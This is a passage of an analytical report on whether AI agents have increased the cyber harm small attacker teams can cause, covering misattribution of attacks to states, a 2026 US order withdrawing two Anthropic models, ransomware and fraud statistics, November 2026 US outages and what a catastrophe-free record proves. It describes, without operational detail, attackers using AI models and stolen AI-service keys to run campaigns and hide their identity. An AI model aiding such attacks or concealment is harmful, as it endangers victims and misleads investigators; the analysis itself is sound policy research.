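An analyst who still assumed that only a state could have done it would usually be wrong. But investigators have other clues, and each one changes the odds:

new odds of a state = old odds × (chance of the clue if a state did it ÷ chance if a small team did it)

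If the attack came from servers that a state group had used before, and a state is 20 times as likely as a small team to use such servers, the chance that a state was responsible rises back to 85%. AI therefore makes misattribution likely only if it also weakens the other clues.

AI could weaken some of the clues used to identify attackers. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. An AI agent can be set to run at any hours. The main evidence, overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and a choice of targets that suited Chinese intelligence, would be harder to fake, though some of it is private. Stolen keys to AI services also help hide attackers, because the activity appears to come from the keys' real owner. The French-speaking activist used such keys to run a whole campaign for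 a month.

On the other hand, an AI company's logs can help investigators. Anthropic learned that two members of the Chinese group were students, and that one was interviewing for a job. With an open-weight model, investigators have no such logs to check.

There is some historical evidence for the third step. In February 1998, while the US was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected the Iraqi government. Within weeks, investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and another in Israel. The case shows that a small team can look like a hostile state at a dangerous moment, even without AI, although here investigators found the truth before anyone retaliated.

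States have planted false clues too. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained clues pointing to North Korea, but the US later charged Russian military intelligence officers. An AI model could use public reports on a state's hackers to help a small team imitate them, although there is no public case of a team doing so successfully.

The evidence for the last two steps is much weaker. The US and Britain took about eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, and they did not respond with force despite the damage. No AI-assisted attack by a small team is publicly known to have led one state to attack another. The danger is probably greatest between countries that are already fighting, where officials expect attacks and have less time to investigate. American officials disagreed in public about whether Iran was behind the water attacks of July 2026.

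Even a small chance of a mistake matters when nuclear weapons are involved. In 2022 the US declined to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage". Bahrami and colleagues cite this as a sign that such weapons are becoming more important. But the statement they quote doesn't single out cyberattacks, so it is weak evidence that the US would respond to one with nuclear weapons.

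Blaming the wrong attacker can also hurt victims, even if it doesn't start a war. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required its cyber insurance policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks. If investigators mistook a small team's attack for a state-backed one, the company that was attacked could lose its payout.

### The American order to withdraw two models

In 2026 the US government began to restrict AI models themselves. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme for the government to examine companies' advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The reviews focus on cyber capabilities and other national security concerns, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

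Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to share its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reports that the requirement covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models stayed available.

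The government did not publish the order. Anthropic, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), said officials cited national security concerns, but Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that the company complained they gave no specifics. DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought the order might be a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

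On 30 June the department withdrew the restrictions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it wasn't clear why officials had changed their minds. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI had confirmed days earlier that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations.

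Officials were willing to disrupt two leading American companies with these actions, which is good evidence that they were worried but poor evidence of how dangerous the models were. They may have had secret information about a serious flaw that Anthropic then repaired, or they may have overreacted and corrected the mistake, and the public facts fit both explanations.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein objects that the government has enormous power over these models but no clear standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that volatile US policy undercuts safety efforts around the world. If a company can't predict what will trigger a government order, it will struggle to design its models to avoid one.

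The order was badly suited to stopping small teams. It covered foreigners, although an attacker could also be American. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from approved customers. The attackers in Anthropic's September report had used the company's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on Fable or Mythos, which may be because their safeguards worked or because Anthropic missed some. Restricting the newest models could still delay worse attacks, but only until someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability.

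## Whether the harm shows in attack and loss statistics

Individual cases show that attackers use AI, but not whether AI has increased total harm. To find that out, researchers have to compare attacks and losses before and after capable agents appeared. By the summer of 2025, attackers were using agents to run much of an attack, and far stronger models followed in April 2026.

If AI had greatly increased small teams' leverage, at least five things should have changed, though each could also have changed for another reason.

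| Expected change | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| More attackers | A war, or police breaking up large gangs |
| Less skilled attackers | A glut of stolen passwords |
| Larger victims | Small firms refusing to pay |
| Longer outages | Old equipment or bad weather |
| Higher losses | One very expensive attack, or better reporting |

If all five had changed soon after April 2026, it would be hard to explain without AI. The published figures show nothing so clear.

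### Ransomware before and after capable agents

Ransomware statistics are a good place to look for this harm, because small groups can carry out the attacks and several organisations count them. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) traces the cryptocurrency that victims pay. The FBI counts complaints, and SC Media reports its totals. The security company Bitdefender counts the victims that gangs name on their websites, according to inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026).

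| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom payments worldwide, 2024 and 2025 | $892m | $820m | −8% |
| Complaints to the FBI, 2024 and 2025 | 3,156 | 3,611 | +14% |
| Victims that gangs named, first halves of 2025 and 2026 | 4,381 | 4,641 | +6% |

Ransomware payments probably did not fall in 2025. Chainalysis keeps finding payments after a year ends, so its first estimate for 2025 should not be compared with its revised figure for 2024. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and its first estimate for 2025 was about 1% higher. Gangs still took somewhat less in 2025 than in 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT existed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

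The number of victims that gangs named grew by 50% in 2025, according to data from the tracking site eCrime.ch that Chainalysis cites. If Bitdefender's count is comparable, growth then slowed sharply in the first half of 2026. One would expect faster growth if the models of April had started a wave of attacks, but only about three months of those figures come after April. *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* (Coker, 2026) reports that attacks then rose by 19% from June to July, though one month is too short to establish a trend.

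These totals would also hide a large change among small teams. Coveware is a company that helps victims respond to extortion. Its report *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) attributes 6% of the attacks it handled from July to September to "lone wolves", who work outside the known gangs. If AI had doubled their attacks from 3% of the old total, that total would have risen by only 3%. The lone wolves' share is therefore more informative than the total, and their place in Coveware's ranking was unchanged from the previous quarter.

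Attackers also haven't become better at getting paid. Just over 20% of incidents ended in a ransom payment, according to Coveware. That rate has barely moved from a year earlier, when 23% of victims paid, according to ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025). AI can help a criminal steal files, but a victim with good backups still has little reason to trust the criminal's promise to delete the stolen copies.

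### Targets, skill and ways in

Corsin Camichel, founder of eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers were making fewer large intrusions and attacking more small and medium-sized firms. That is evidence against target uplift, at least in 2025. The shift also fits the model by Murray and colleagues, in which AI helped ransomware gangs much more against small firms than against large ones.

There is better evidence that attacking has become easier. Criminals called initial access brokers break into networks and sell access to others. The research company Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis that the average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. It attributes the fall partly to AI-assisted tools, but also to automation and a large supply of stolen passwords. Capable AI agents did not exist for much of that period, and control of a large company's whole network still sells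 at a premium. The number of private offers peaked at 1,127 in June 2025, and by January 2026 it was only 4% higher than a year earlier.

How attackers get in could help show what AI contributes. Faster exploit development should lead to more break-ins through unpatched software, while AI that writes convincing messages should lead to more through email. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's survey of victims, malicious email caused 26% of attacks, up from 19% in the previous year's survey. This rise fits the email explanation better than the exploit one. However, the survey covers attacks over the previous year, so it provides little evidence about the models released since April.

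The available figures on attacks against critical infrastructure mostly concern states. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that Britain's NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75% of them to hostile states. Criminals, activists and unidentified attackers account for the other 50 or so.

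Attacks can be numerous without causing much damage. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, analysed 8,257 incidents for its 2026 report, and just over half were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Hinton (2026) reports in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact* that operators of essential services call these attacks "noise". Ideologically motivated attackers carried out 57% of the incidents but caused no large-scale or significant harm. ENISA considers financially motivated attackers, who carried out 29%, more damaging.

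### Large losses and long outages

Total losses depend heavily on a few attacks. In 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and cost an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), the most of any cyber event in British history. That is three times what all ransomware victims worldwide paid that year, according to Chainalysis. Total losses would look steady if a similar attack happened in 2026 and would seem to collapse if none did, regardless of AI's effect.

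Small groups may already have been able to cause large losses without capable AI agents. In July 2025 British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 on suspicion of cyberattacks on Marks & Spencer and two other retailers. The disruption at Marks & Spencer cut its market value by hundreds of millions of pounds. The attackers reportedly got in by tricking people, which doesn't require AI.

Average recovery costs show no clear trend either. Sophos put the mean cost of recovering from ransomware, excluding the ransom, at $1.7 million, up 11% from 2025 but below the $2.73 million the same survey found in 2024.

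The FBI's figure for ransomware losses nearly tripled, from $12 million in 2024 to $32 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is only about $9,000 per complaint, because it leaves out lost business and staff time, and many victims report no loss. Ransomware isn't among the ten costliest crimes listed by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, while investment fraud ranks first at $8.6 billion.

AI is easier to find in the fraud figures. More than 22,000 people who complained to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, and they lost over $893 million, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That equals about 5% of the $17.6 billion in cyber fraud losses the FBI recorded. These losses are serious, but this kind of fraud doesn't disable a safeguard.

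Insurance figures are a late and incomplete measure of the harm. American regulators publish data on cyber insurance claims annually, so the 2026 figures won't appear until 2027. Insured losses also leave out some of the largest attacks, such as the one on Jaguar Land Rover, which reportedly had no cyber insurance.

Weather would hide all but a very large attack in the statistics on power cuts. American customers lost power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, nearly twice the average for the previous decade, and the US Energy Information Administration attributes 80% of those hours to hurricanes. An attack that left every customer without power for one extra hour would be enormous, but its effect on the average would be much smaller than the difference between a calm year and a stormy one.

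Banks' IT systems also fail often without being attacked. A British parliamentary committee found that nine large banks and building societies had at least 158 IT failures between January 2023 and February 2025, lasting more than 800 hours in total. Common causes were faulty software, system changes and problems at suppliers.

### Why the counts are unreliable

Some victims pay to keep attacks secret, which keeps those attacks out of the statistics. Coveware reports that chat logs leaked in 2026 from an extortion gang called the Silent Ransom Group identified several companies that had done this.

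Counts from gangs' websites can rise even when attacks don't. Gangs sometimes list old victims again or copy each other's, and they have more reason to list companies that refuse to pay. Suppose gangs attack 1,000 companies every year and list only those that refuse. If the share that pays falls from 40% to 28%, the number listed rises by 20%, from 600 to 720.

Each company also sees different kinds of victims. Chainalysis found a median payment of about $60,000 in 2025, while Coveware's clients paid a median of $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Most of that gap probably reflects which victims hire Coveware. AI developers' data is limited in a similar way, because they see only their own users.

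Security companies gain when their customers are frightened. Coveware opened its October report with a letter warning law firms that the current campaign would affect most of America's 100 largest firms. It admitted that it hates using such fear-based messaging, but said the risk justified it. The company may be right, but its forecast deserves less weight than its counts of payments, which were less alarming.

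The best sign of a recent increase is that British organisations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the Information Commissioner's Office between July and September 2026, more than in any earlier quarter (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). Organisations have a legal duty to report serious breaches of personal data, so this count depends less than most on their willingness to report. The timing also fits the argument about AI. Some security firms were so busy that they turned victims away.

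However, the previous record dates from 2023, before capable AI agents existed. That year about 90 organisations reported breaches involving one outsourcing company, Capita, so a single attack on a shared supplier can produce a large jump. The regulator's figures also don't show which attackers used AI. And the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, gave some attackers a motive unrelated to better tools.

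### The American outages of November 2026

The US had technology failures on every weekday from Thursday 12 to Tuesday 17 November, according to *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, 2026). They included a Microsoft outage that affected email and a temporary disruption to the National Security Agency's network. *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a failure at 17 air-traffic centres on Friday 13 November halted flights nationwide and led to about 12,462 cancellations. Some banks also had outages.

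Many people suspected an attack. Skinner reports that the activist Laura Loomer blamed foreign adversaries without evidence and told Americans to keep cash on hand, and that politicians from both parties asked for more information. On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that the disruptions were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack.

That statement alone wouldn't rule out small teams, since one person attacking one bank is neither coordinated nor state-sponsored. Officials also attributed the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching, according to *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This explanation is fairly credible, because engineers usually know which change they made just before a system failed. But officials gave it within a week, and investigators sometimes take months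 to discover an intruder.

In one incident from the same period, hackers did leak data on JPMorgan Chase customers, but officials treated it as separate from the outages. Counting every alarming headline that week as part of one event would have mixed a theft with several accidents.

Large outages can occur on four weekdays in a row by chance. If outages are unrelated and one weekday in ten has an outage large enough for the national news, a run of at least four such days would begin about once in 40 years. If one weekday in five has such an outage, a run would begin about once in three years. Journalists report smaller failures once people are worried, so the second figure may be closer to the truth.

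The outages may not have been fully independent either. Microsoft releases its regular patches on the second Tuesday of each month, which was 10 November, so many organisations were probably changing their systems that week. The growing number of patches could therefore cause more outages even without an attacker. Emerson Brooking, an expert on international security, also raised this risk with Skinner. Nobody has published evidence that flaws found by AI led to the patches in this case.

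### What the absence of a catastrophe proves

No small team is publicly known to have used AI to cause a catastrophe, such as cutting off a large city's water or payments for weeks. How reassuring that is depends on how long the quiet period has lasted. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is

e^(−λT)

This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Eighteen months have passed since the summer of 2025, so the bound is 3/1.5, or two catastrophes a year. If we count only the eight months since April 2026, the bound is 4.5 a year.

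The bound is the highest rate consistent with the record, and the true rate could be far lower. Comparing particular rates is more useful.

| True rate | Chance of 18 months without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two a year | 5% |
| One a year | 22% |
| One every 10 years | 86% |
| One every 50 years | 97% |

The absence of catastrophes so far is therefore decent evidence that they don't happen every few months. But it hardly helps us tell whether to expect one every ten years or one every 50, and a government would prepare very differently for the two.

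The calculation also assumes that the rate is constant, but AI keeps improving. If the rate has been rising, most of the danger in the 18 months came near the end, and the earlier months are weak evidence about the current rate.

| How the rate changes | Highest rate now | Catastrophes expected over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2.0 a year | 2.0 |
| Doubles every year | 3.2 a year | 4.6 |
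| Doubles every six months | 4.7 a year | 10.3 |

These are again upper bounds, not forecasts of ten catastrophes. They show that a short quiet period can rule out little when conditions are changing quickly. Better defences could also lower the rate, and the same record would then be more reassuring.

Serious intrusions would give an earlier warning than catastrophes, because they are more common. Suppose one in 100 becomes a catastrophe. If catastrophes rose from one every ten years to one a year, serious intrusions would rise from 10 a year to 100, and a country that counted them consistently would notice within months. The NCSC's figure of more than 200 infrastructure incidents could be the start of such a series, if the agency publishes it every year, keeps the same definition of an incident and separates small teams from states.
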